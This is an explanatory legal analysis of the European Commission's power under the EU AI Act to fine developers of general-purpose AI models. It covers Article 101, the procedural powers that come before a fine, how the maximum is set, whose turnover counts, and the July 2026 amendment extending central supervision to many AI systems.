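# EU Fines on Developers of General-Purpose AI Models: Legal Basis, Procedure and Limits

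## Who enforces the AI Act, and what a direct fine is

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It imposes duties on companies that develop AI, sell it or use it in their work. Regulators in the 27 member states supervise most of these companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, and has been able to fine them directly since 2 August 2026.

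So an EU institution can already fine a model developer directly, but it is unsettled how far this power reaches and whether it would survive a court challenge. By early December 2026 the Commission had not used the power to fine anyone, so the EU courts have had no such fine to review.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, and the division of work between the Commission and national regulators depends heavily on this distinction. A model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds the other parts a user needs, such as an interface. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* take this account from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, published by the Austrian communications regulator RTR, gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example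 of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a model as general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which matters when a model causes harm during its developer's own tests. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb, summarised in its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't.

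OpenAI is the provider of both GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, an AI system, because it develops them and offers them in the EU under its own name. A law firm whose staff draft letters with ChatGPT is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a software company builds a contract-checking tool on GPT-4 and sells it under its own brand, that company is the provider of the tool. OpenAI remains the provider of the model, and only OpenAI can face a Commission fine for breaking the model rules. The software company would become a model provider only if it retrained GPT-4 so heavily that the modification took more than one-third of the computing power of the original training, the threshold set in the guidelines.

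The AI Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly to include offering a model through downloads, cloud services or a programming interface. The Commission also includes internal use if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

### The duties behind the fines

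The basic duties are mostly about documents and disclosure. A provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its architecture, training process and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI enforcement arm, on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
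- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have reserved their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it trained the model on;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it has no establishment there.

An open-source provider is exempt from the documentation duties and does not need a representative if it releases its model under a genuinely free licence, makes no money from the model and publishes the weights. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

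Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers posed by the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and misuse. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss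 of human control among the harms of concern.

An open-source licence does not reduce a provider's obligations at this level. RTR puts the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released openly in July 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Classification is also likely to cause lawsuits. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) expected challenges mainly from providers whose models the Commission designates even though they fall below the threshold. They thought the threshold was quickly becoming outdated as smaller models improved.

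Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that translates the duties into concrete measures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A provider that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaches these duties or obstructs an investigation up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

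### The AI Office is part of the Commission

The Commission decides whether to fine a model developer, though lawyers and journalists often name the AI Office as shorthand, as in the law firm Simmons & Simmons' note *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. The office has no legal existence of its own. Article 3 of the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and adds that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. Administratively, it belongs to the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, as Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established* explains. Article 88, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces in *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the model rules and requires it to entrust the work to the office. A company that wants to challenge a fine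 therefore has to sue the Commission.

The legislators kept the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models inside the Commission. This choice matters legally because the EU courts have been warier of giving discretionary powers to agencies than to the Commission. Novelli and colleagues compared enforcement inside the Commission with a separate EU agency and with a mixture of the two, and they preferred the mixture.

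It also means the office competes for staff within the Commission's budget. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning research group, put the number working on enforcement at about 35 and argued that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, the Act has required "adequate resources" for the office since July 2026, but this requirement is subject to the normal budget procedure and doesn't guarantee a particular number of staff.

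Although the Commission's powers over model providers are exclusive, others can prompt it to use them. A national regulator that needs help with its own work can ask the Commission to act against a provider. A company that builds on a model can lodge a complaint about the model's provider. The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a formal alert by simple majority, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. A guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, suggests that these routes may matter a good deal because the Commission has promised signatories of the code "increased trust" and narrower monitoring.

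### Direct and indirect enforcement

Member states normally enforce EU law. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, requires them to take the national measures needed to carry out binding EU acts. In practice, the EU sets the duty, a national authority investigates and imposes the penalty, and the company appeals to a national court. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, for example, national data protection authorities issue the fines and must follow a cooperation procedure in cross-border cases.

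National market surveillance authorities enforce much of the AI Act. They check most AI systems and fine companies under penalty rules set by each member state. Enforcement therefore depends on 27 governments, and the early signs were poor. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them. The list is a crude measure of readiness, but the contact point is supposed to be the market surveillance authority, so a missing entry is hard to dismiss as a formality.

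With a direct fine, the Commission itself investigates the company, decides that it has broken the law, sets the amount and addresses the decision to it, without going through a national authority. National bodies become involved only if the company refuses to pay. Article 299 of the same treaty makes the decision enforceable, and the courts and bailiffs of the country concerned then collect the money under their ordinary civil procedure, without reconsidering whether the fine was justified. The EU has long used direct fines in competition law and more recently against large online platforms, but they remain an exception.

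In the earlier example, the Commission oversees GPT-4 because it is a model. An amendment of July 2026 also gave it authority over many of the systems that developers build on their own models, including ChatGPT. A national authority still oversees the contract-checking tool because the tool's maker did not develop the model.

### Limits from the treaties, and the courts that apply them

An exception of this kind needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that authorises it. Under the principle of conferral, in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the powers that the member states have given it. Its legislature therefore cannot create a new fine just because it thinks one would be useful, as a national parliament usually can.

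The AI Act is based chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers harmonising national laws for the internal market. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, also relies on it. Article 114 does not mention fines. The central legal doubt about the regime is whether a power to harmonise national laws includes a power for the Commission to punish companies. Article 88 of the Act does not resolve this doubt, because it preserves "the division of competences between Member States and the Union based on the Treaties" without specifying where the Union's powers end.

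A company that challenges a Commission fine goes first to the General Court, which examines both the facts and the law. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Both courts are part of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 101 gives the judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission concedes that its own guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

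An appeal against a fine is also the most likely way for the legal basis to come before the EU courts. The two-month deadline for challenging the AI Act directly passed in 2024, and companies rarely have standing to bring such a challenge. But Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company that is contesting a decision argue that the law behind it is invalid. A fined developer could therefore dispute both the Commission's findings and its power to impose fines in the same case.

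### When the rules began to apply

The Act's starting dates are staggered, and commentators have often got them wrong.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers began to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers began to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought older models into compliance |

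The confusion comes from *Article 113*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. It sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists chapters that apply a year earlier, including those on model duties and penalties. The fining power in Article 101 is in the penalties chapter, but it follows the general date because the list ends "with the exception of Article 101". A reader who missed that exception would date the power to August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and order corrective measures also started in August 2026, because they are in a chapter that is not on the early list. Simmons & Simmons complained at the time that the earlier date for investigatory powers had been "widely reported".

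For a year, model providers had binding duties but faced no Commission fine for ignoring them. The AI Office spent that year in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and it told signatories of the code that it would treat incomplete compliance as good faith. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the dialogues as a "first tool of choice" that would continue after August 2026, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Article 113 does not settle whether the Commission may fine a breach that ended before 2 August 2026. A company fined for such a breach would have an obvious argument that the penalty did not yet apply when it acted.

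Under *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of models such as GPT-4 that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model that first reached the EU market in September 2025 had to meet the rules from its first day there.

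## Article 101: the Commission's power to fine model developers

### How the power arose

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their intended use and left enforcement to national authorities. A model that can serve almost any purpose didn't fit this scheme. In December 2022 the member states added an article on general-purpose AI systems that might be put to high-risk uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for the underlying models, which it called foundation models.

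Negotiators merged the two approaches late in 2023. The plan for central enforcement appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Council's presidency to member states' ambassadors before the final round of talks. The presidency argued that rules for models needed "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", while national authorities would keep supervising AI systems. It reasoned that placing the AI Office inside the Commission would make the best use of resources, and that the office would become an international reference point as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models.

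The annexes to the note contained early versions of almost all the final enforcement articles, but left the maximum fine blank, at "[X]%" of turnover. The ambassadors endorsed a later draft on 2 February 2024, and *euaiact.com* reproduces its fining provision as *Article 72a Fines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* (2024). That draft set the ceiling at 3% of turnover or €15 million. Both drafts also delayed fines by a year to give providers time to adapt. The final Article 101 omits this delay, but the exception in Article 113 has much the same effect.

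### The powers that come before a fine

Articles 88 to 94 set out what the Commission can do to a model provider short of fining it. The Commission's exclusive powers under Article 88 cover only Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers, so a data protection authority can still act against the same developer under privacy law. According to recital 162, the AI Office can open an investigation on its own initiative, after its routine monitoring, or at the request of a national authority.

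Article 89 covers monitoring and complaints. The AI Office may check whether providers comply with the Act and with approved codes of practice (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). Two days before its powers began, the Commission opened a complaints channel for downstream providers, the companies that build on a model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give its name and contact details, and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

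Having to put their names to a complaint will probably deter some of the companies best placed to make one. A software firm that depends on a developer's model has a commercial reason not to be named, even though the Commission promises confidentiality. People who work with a developer can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool. Article 89 does not give ordinary users a right to complain. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that they could complain under Article 85 to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but acknowledges that this reading is untested.

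Article 90 allows the scientific panel to alert the AI Office that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. Before the Commission uses its powers in response to an alert, it must inform the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative.

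Most cases are likely to start with a request for information under *Article 91*. The European Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for errors.

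Article 91 is worded more strictly than the equivalent rule for AI systems. For AI systems, the July 2026 amendment distinguishes a "simple request", which a company may decline to answer, from a binding decision. Article 91 doesn't provide for voluntary requests, and the provider "shall supply" the information.

Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the Board, to test the model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance where the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. If the Office began a compliance evaluation without first asking for information, the provider would therefore have a ground to challenge it. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*). Its procedural regulation of July 2026, *Commission Implementing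 Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adds model weights to the list.

Article 93 contains the most drastic powers. The Commission may request that a provider:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the duty to appoint a representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

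*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider withdraw a model, and a provider that refuses can be fined. The 2023 draft allowed the Commission to require withdrawal only after an evaluation had raised serious concern about systemic risk. *Article 93* lists withdrawal separately, without that condition. The Commission must still show that withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate", and a court would expect strong evidence before accepting the removal of a widely used model.

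Article 93 may also cause trouble because the power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Suppose a developer of such a model has not done adequate adversarial testing. The Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55 but has no express power to request that it comply by doing the testing. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and then request measures to reduce a risk, even though the size of that risk may be unknown because the testing was not done.

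A provider can also offer commitments during what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. The AI Act version is narrower because it is open only to providers of models with systemic risk, and only for measures that reduce such a risk. A developer accused of publishing a poor training summary, for example, can't settle the case this way.

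It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a developer directly for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but a commitment is offered by the developer. The 2026 amendment expressly makes broken commitments punishable for AI systems, and Article 101 has no equivalent. The Commission can instead reopen the case and fine the original breach, or formally request the promised measure and fine the developer if it refuses. Either would take longer than fining the broken commitment directly.

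Article 94 gives model developers basic procedural rights by applying Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces the cross-reference. Under Article 18, an authority must give exact reasons for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally allow the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand, though it can act first in urgent cases. Article 101 adds a separate right to be heard before the Commission imposes a fine.

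Christoph describes the powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures as "graduated", designed to escalate in sequence. This is a fair account of how the Commission intends to work, but the law doesn't require it to follow that sequence before imposing a fine. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls Article 101 a "free-standing" power. If a provider has plainly failed to publish a training summary, the Commission can start a fining case without first evaluating the provider's model or requesting a measure.

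### Grounds for a fine

Article 101 allows a fine on four grounds. A provider is liable if it intentionally or negligently:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

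The Act doesn't list the "relevant provisions". They must include Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu argues that they probably also include the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the duty to appoint an EU representative and the general duty to cooperate with regulators. The first two are easy to accept because they are specific duties in the chapter that the Commission enforces.

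The duty to cooperate is a more doubtful basis for a fine. If every failure to cooperate were already punishable as a breach of a relevant provision, the separate grounds for ignoring a request, a measure or an evaluation would add very little. Article 49 of the Charter, which requires offences to have a clear basis in law, also weighs against punishing a company under such a general duty. It would be legally safer for the Commission to make a specific request and fine the company for refusing it.

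### Intent and negligence

To impose a fine, the Commission must show fault as well as a breach. The Court of Justice explained what fault means for company fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), a data protection case. The Berlin data protection authority had fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court closed the case because the authority had not attributed the breach to an identified person within the company.

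The Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company directly, without identifying the employee responsible or showing that management knew. But it also held that the company must be at fault. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking a particular rule.

The judgment concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but its reasoning should carry over, since Article 101 also uses the words "intentionally" and "negligently". A developer could not escape a fine for a misleading answer by showing that a junior engineer had compiled it and no director had read it. It would have a better defence where the duty is vague, such as the duty to assess systemic risks, because the methods for doing so are still changing. A developer that followed the Commission's own guidelines could plausibly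 argue that it could not have known its assessment was inadequate, even though the guidelines don't bind the courts.

### How the Commission sets the amount

The Commission must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. Article 101 contains no formula, starting amount or scale of seriousness. *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a guide to the penalties by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that the size of a fine is harder to predict than it is for AI systems, where the more detailed criteria include the company's financial capacity, cooperation and previous infringements. The guide still expects more certainty overall for model developers, because they deal with one authority rather than 27. Until the Commission has decided several cases, however, its fines may not be much easier to predict than those of national authorities applying more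 detailed criteria.

When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account commitments made binding under Article 93 and voluntary commitments "made in relevant codes of practice". Article 101 doesn't specify whether such commitments should lower the fine. The natural reading is that they should, since the legislators wanted to encourage companies to sign the code. A signatory that tried to follow the code and fell short has a good claim to a reduction.

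The argument is weaker for a signatory that ignored its commitments. By signing, the company accepted a detailed description of what compliance involves, so the Commission could use the signature as evidence that the company knew what the Act required. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, have no commitments for the Commission to count in their favour. They shouldn't be fined more merely for staying out of a voluntary scheme, although Christoph notes that the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

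The Commission can still conclude that a provider that signed a code of practice broke the law. The 2023 draft from the Council of the European Union included a "presumption of conformity" for providers that followed an approved code, which would have required the Commission to disprove their compliance. The final Act does not include that presumption.

### The ceiling

The maximum fine is the higher of two amounts. If *T* is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, then:

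maximum fine = max(3% × *T*, €15 million)

At a turnover of €500 million, 3% of turnover equals €15 million. The ceiling is €15 million for companies below that turnover and 3% of turnover for companies above it.

The small and mid-sized developers in the table below are invented. The figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company, comes from Christoph, who calculated that 3% of its turnover would exceed €9 billion.

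| Developer | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| At the crossover | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| Mid-sized | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| Alphabet | over €300 billion | over €9 billion | over €9 billion | 3% |

Relative to turnover, the ceiling is therefore highest for the smallest companies. For AI systems, the Act caps fines on small and medium-sized firms at whichever amount is lower. Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up must rely on the general requirement of proportionality. A fine of 75% of annual turnover would almost certainly fail that test except in extreme circumstances, but start-ups would have to establish this case by case.

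Under Article 101, a model developer that refuses access to its model faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches its safety duties. Christoph also describes a lower ceiling, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or deny access to a model, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures match the ceiling in Article 99 for misleading information about AI systems, which may be the source of the error.

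The choice of year can greatly affect the maximum fine for AI companies, whose revenues sometimes grow several times over in a year. In competition law, the "preceding" year normally means the last full financial year before the decision, and the same reading would be natural here. If a developer's turnover rose from €1 billion in the year of the breach to €3 billion in the year before the decision, its maximum fine would rise from €30 million to €90 million during the investigation.

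Article 101 also leaves open how the ceiling works when a developer commits several breaches. It has no equivalent of the GDPR rule that the total fine for linked breaches may not exceed the maximum for the most serious one. A developer that failed to publish a training summary and then gave misleading answers about it could argue that a single ceiling covers both breaches, and the Commission could reply that they are separate infringements.

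### Whose turnover counts

Article 101 refers to providers and "their annual total worldwide turnover". Many developers belong to larger groups, and the text doesn't specify whether the group's turnover counts. Suppose a subsidiary with a turnover of €100 million develops a model, and its parent group has a turnover of €100 billion. The maximum fine is €15 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts, but €3 billion if the group's does.

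Freshfields describes the ceiling as 3% of "group turnover" without explaining why. The best support for this reading is *Deutsche Wohnen*, a data protection case. The Court of Justice held there that the maximum GDPR fine depends on the turnover of the "undertaking", a competition law term for an economic unit that may include a parent company and its subsidiaries.

The Court confirmed this in *ILVA* (C-383/23, 2025). ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Prosecutors sought a fine of 1.5 million Danish kroner (about €200,000), based on the turnover of the group that owned the chain. A Danish court imposed only 100,000 kroner, partly because the prosecutors had charged ILVA alone. The Court of Justice agreed with the prosecutors about using group turnover. The undertaking's turnover determines the maximum fine, and the authority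 must also consider the undertaking's real economic capacity when choosing an amount that is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

These judgments don't apply straightforwardly to Article 101. The GDPR's fining article uses the word "undertaking", which a recital defines by reference to competition law. Article 101 of the AI Act uses "provider", which the Act defines as a natural or legal person or a public body. Recital 169, which explains the model fines and is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, doesn't mention competition law's concept of an undertaking.

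Elsewhere, the Act distinguishes between a "provider" and an "undertaking". Article 99, on AI systems, sets percentage ceilings when "the offender is an undertaking". The 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex refers to "providers forming part of the same undertaking", which makes sense only if an undertaking can contain more than one provider. A company facing a fine could argue that the legislators could have referred to the whole group in Article 101 but chose not to, and that courts should not stretch the wording of a penalty to make it heavier.

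The Commission's best reply is that a ceiling based on the subsidiary alone would be easy to avoid. A group could place its models in a company with little revenue of its own and cap its possible fine at €15 million. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the same words the Court relied on in *ILVA* when it told authorities to consider the group's economic capacity. But that requirement governs how the Commission sets a fine below the ceiling and can't by itself raise the ceiling.

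The company has the better argument on the wording alone, but the Court often gives considerable weight to a law's purpose and might well prefer the reading that makes the fine a real deterrent to large groups. The dispute matters most for subsidiaries of large technology groups, and less for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is developing and selling access to models. In a subsidiary's case, the Commission may try to avoid the dispute by showing that the parent company is itself the provider, because it has the model developed and markets it under its own name.

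### The missing power to impose daily penalties

A fine punishes a company for past conduct, whereas a periodic penalty payment pressures it to change its present conduct, because the amount grows every day until the company complies. Periodic penalty payments are especially useful against a company that refuses to hand over information.

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only once, where it lists the factors that the Commission must consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The sentence that grants the Commission its power refers only to fines. The article sets no daily rate or maximum for periodic penalty payments and does not list the situations in which they would apply. The EU courts' unlimited jurisdiction also covers only fines.

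The drafting history suggests an oversight. The phrase was already in the Council's draft of November 2023, when the maximum fine was still blank, and in the draft that ambassadors endorsed in February 2024. Neither draft granted a power to impose daily payments. The same passage also mistakenly omits the verb "take" in "The Commission shall also into account commitments". Both errors remain in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. The drafters probably copied the passage from a law that provided for both kinds of penalty.

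Other EU laws explicitly grant the power to impose periodic penalty payments. For example, companies that fail to make certain notifications under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation are liable to "fines and periodic penalty payments", according to a Commission regulation on EUR-Lex. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also grants this power for AI systems, with a list of situations, a daily maximum and full court review. The legislators didn't amend Article 101 at the same time. A model developer could cite this as evidence that the legislators decided against daily penalties for models, but it is just as likely that they were focused on AI systems and overlooked the problem.

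The Commission's procedural regulation is inconsistent about which penalties the Commission can impose. Its introduction describes Article 101 as a power "to fine" providers, but its rules on time limits refer several times to "fines or periodic penalty payments", as if the Commission could impose both. These references can't give the Commission the power to impose periodic penalty payments, because an implementing act may only set out how to apply a law and may not add to its essential elements.

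To justify a daily penalty on a model developer, the Commission could point to recital 169, which describes the model duties as enforceable "inter alia" (among other things) by fines. This is weak support, because the other means of enforcement could be the measures in Article 93, and a recital can't grant a power that the articles leave out. If the Commission imposed such a penalty under the present text, the developer would have a strong case for annulment.

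The Commission can still fine a developer up to the full ceiling for refusing to cooperate. It can take the length of the refusal into account and start another case if the refusal continues. The threat of a fine above €9 billion may be enough to make a company of Alphabet's size cooperate. But before each fine, the Commission must issue preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. A developer that wanted to delay an urgent safety evaluation would therefore know that penalties could not start accumulating on the day it missed the deadline.

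## The 2026 amendment: fines on AI systems and the division with national authorities

Most people use AI models through products such as ChatGPT, but Article 101 does not cover breaches of the Act's rules on those products. Before July 2026, the Act let the AI Office supervise products that a developer built on its own model, but did not set out how the Commission could fine the developer over them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added those rules. The Commission now has one fining power for models and another for many AI systems. The newer power comes with on-site inspections and daily penalties, which the model rules do not provide for.

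### Which systems the Commission supervises

The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for:

- AI systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same provider developed both the system and the model, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking;
- AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

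ChatGPT is on the list because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and the model. For the large platforms, it doesn't matter who developed the model. If a very large social network licenses a model from another company and builds it into its search box, the AI Office supervises the resulting system.

National authorities keep some systems even where one company developed both the system and the model:

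- systems related to products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys;
- high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- high-risk systems used in the administration of justice.

These exceptions don't apply to systems on very large platforms. Systems used by EU institutions are also outside the AI Office's remit, because the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees them.

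The exception for public authorities and financial institutions is badly drafted. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions. Read literally, the exception would not cover the police or border guards. The legislators can hardly have intended this. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the negotiations, the Council sought exceptions for law enforcement and border management. A court would probably apply the Article 74(6) condition only to financial institutions, so that public authorities would still be covered by the exception.

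The AI Office has exclusive competence over the providers of these systems, but over deployers only if they are the provider themselves or belong to the same undertaking. If a Dutch town council uses ChatGPT to help process benefit claims, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, while a Dutch authority supervises the council's use of it.

The new articles on investigations and fines mostly refer to "operators", which the Act defines to include importers and distributors (see Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But Article 75 limits the AI Office's competence to providers and related deployers, so independent importers and distributors should remain under national supervision.

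### Disputes over the dividing line

Many governments disliked this division of work. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 member states on a draft from February 2026. Germany supported central supervision of very large platforms and of systems from developers of models with systemic risk, but was sceptical about going further. It argued that the proposal would make supervision depend on who developed the model rather than on how risky the system was.

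Germany had a point, because two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same risk. The AI Office supervises a tool for screening job applicants if OpenAI sells it, but a national authority supervises an identical tool that a recruitment software company builds on a licensed OpenAI model. However, a chatbot's faults may come from the model's training, which the AI Office already has to examine. If different regulators supervised the model and the chatbot, they would often both have to investigate the same facts.

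Austria objected to the Commission's lack of independence, writing that the AI Office could not "by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". It wanted national authorities to supervise systems used in policing, migration and democratic processes, because a supervisor gains deep insight into the bodies that use them. The final exceptions meet part of this concern, but they don't cover systems used to influence elections. Austria also failed to keep the Act's prohibitions under national enforcement.

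The meaning of "undertaking" was also unclear. The Czech Republic pointed out that Article 99 uses the word for a single offender, while Article 75 uses it for several companies. Italy suggested the word "group", and Parliament wanted "group of undertakings". The final law keeps "undertaking" without defining it. In a joint venture between a model developer and another company, the definition could decide which authority has the power to act. If the wrong authority imposed a fine, the company would have a strong ground for challenging it.

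### Investigations and inspections

The AI Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and must notify the company when it does. Under Article 75a, it can also use its powers before opening an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint. Article 85 lets anyone complain about an AI system.

The AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by binding decision. Answering a simple request is voluntary, but any answer must be correct and not misleading. A company can challenge a binding decision before the EU courts. Austria thought this distinction needlessly weakened the AI Office, because national authorities don't have to offer a voluntary stage.

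The penalty for an incomplete answer to a simple request is unclear. Article 75a requires the AI Office to warn of fines for "incorrect or misleading" voluntary answers, but mentions incomplete answers only for requests made by decision. Article 75c allows fines for incomplete answers to any request. A company that answered voluntarily but left something out could fairly object that the AI Office had not warned it of a fine.

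The AI Office can also order a company to give access to its system, explain how it works and preserve relevant data. During an on-site inspection, its officials may:

- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU;
- examine and copy books, data and other records;
- question staff and record their answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

If the company resists, the national authority must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. In countries that require a judge to authorise such an inspection, the AI Office must apply for permission. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask what the AI Office suspects, how serious it is and how the company is involved. But the judge cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the AI Office's file. Only the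 EU courts can review whether the decision to inspect is lawful.

Suppose the AI Office wants to search a developer's Dublin office for safety tests of a chatbot. If Irish law requires authorisation, an Irish judge could refuse a plan to copy every employee's private messages as excessive, but could not refuse the whole search on the ground that a written request would have been enough. The developer would have to make that argument in the EU courts, probably after the search.

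The Council of the European Union's February draft expressly protected lawyers' confidential communications and journalistic material from these powers. The final law dropped that clause. Recital 33 still requires the AI Office to comply with the Charter, so a company can claim legal privilege, but it must rely on general principles and case law.

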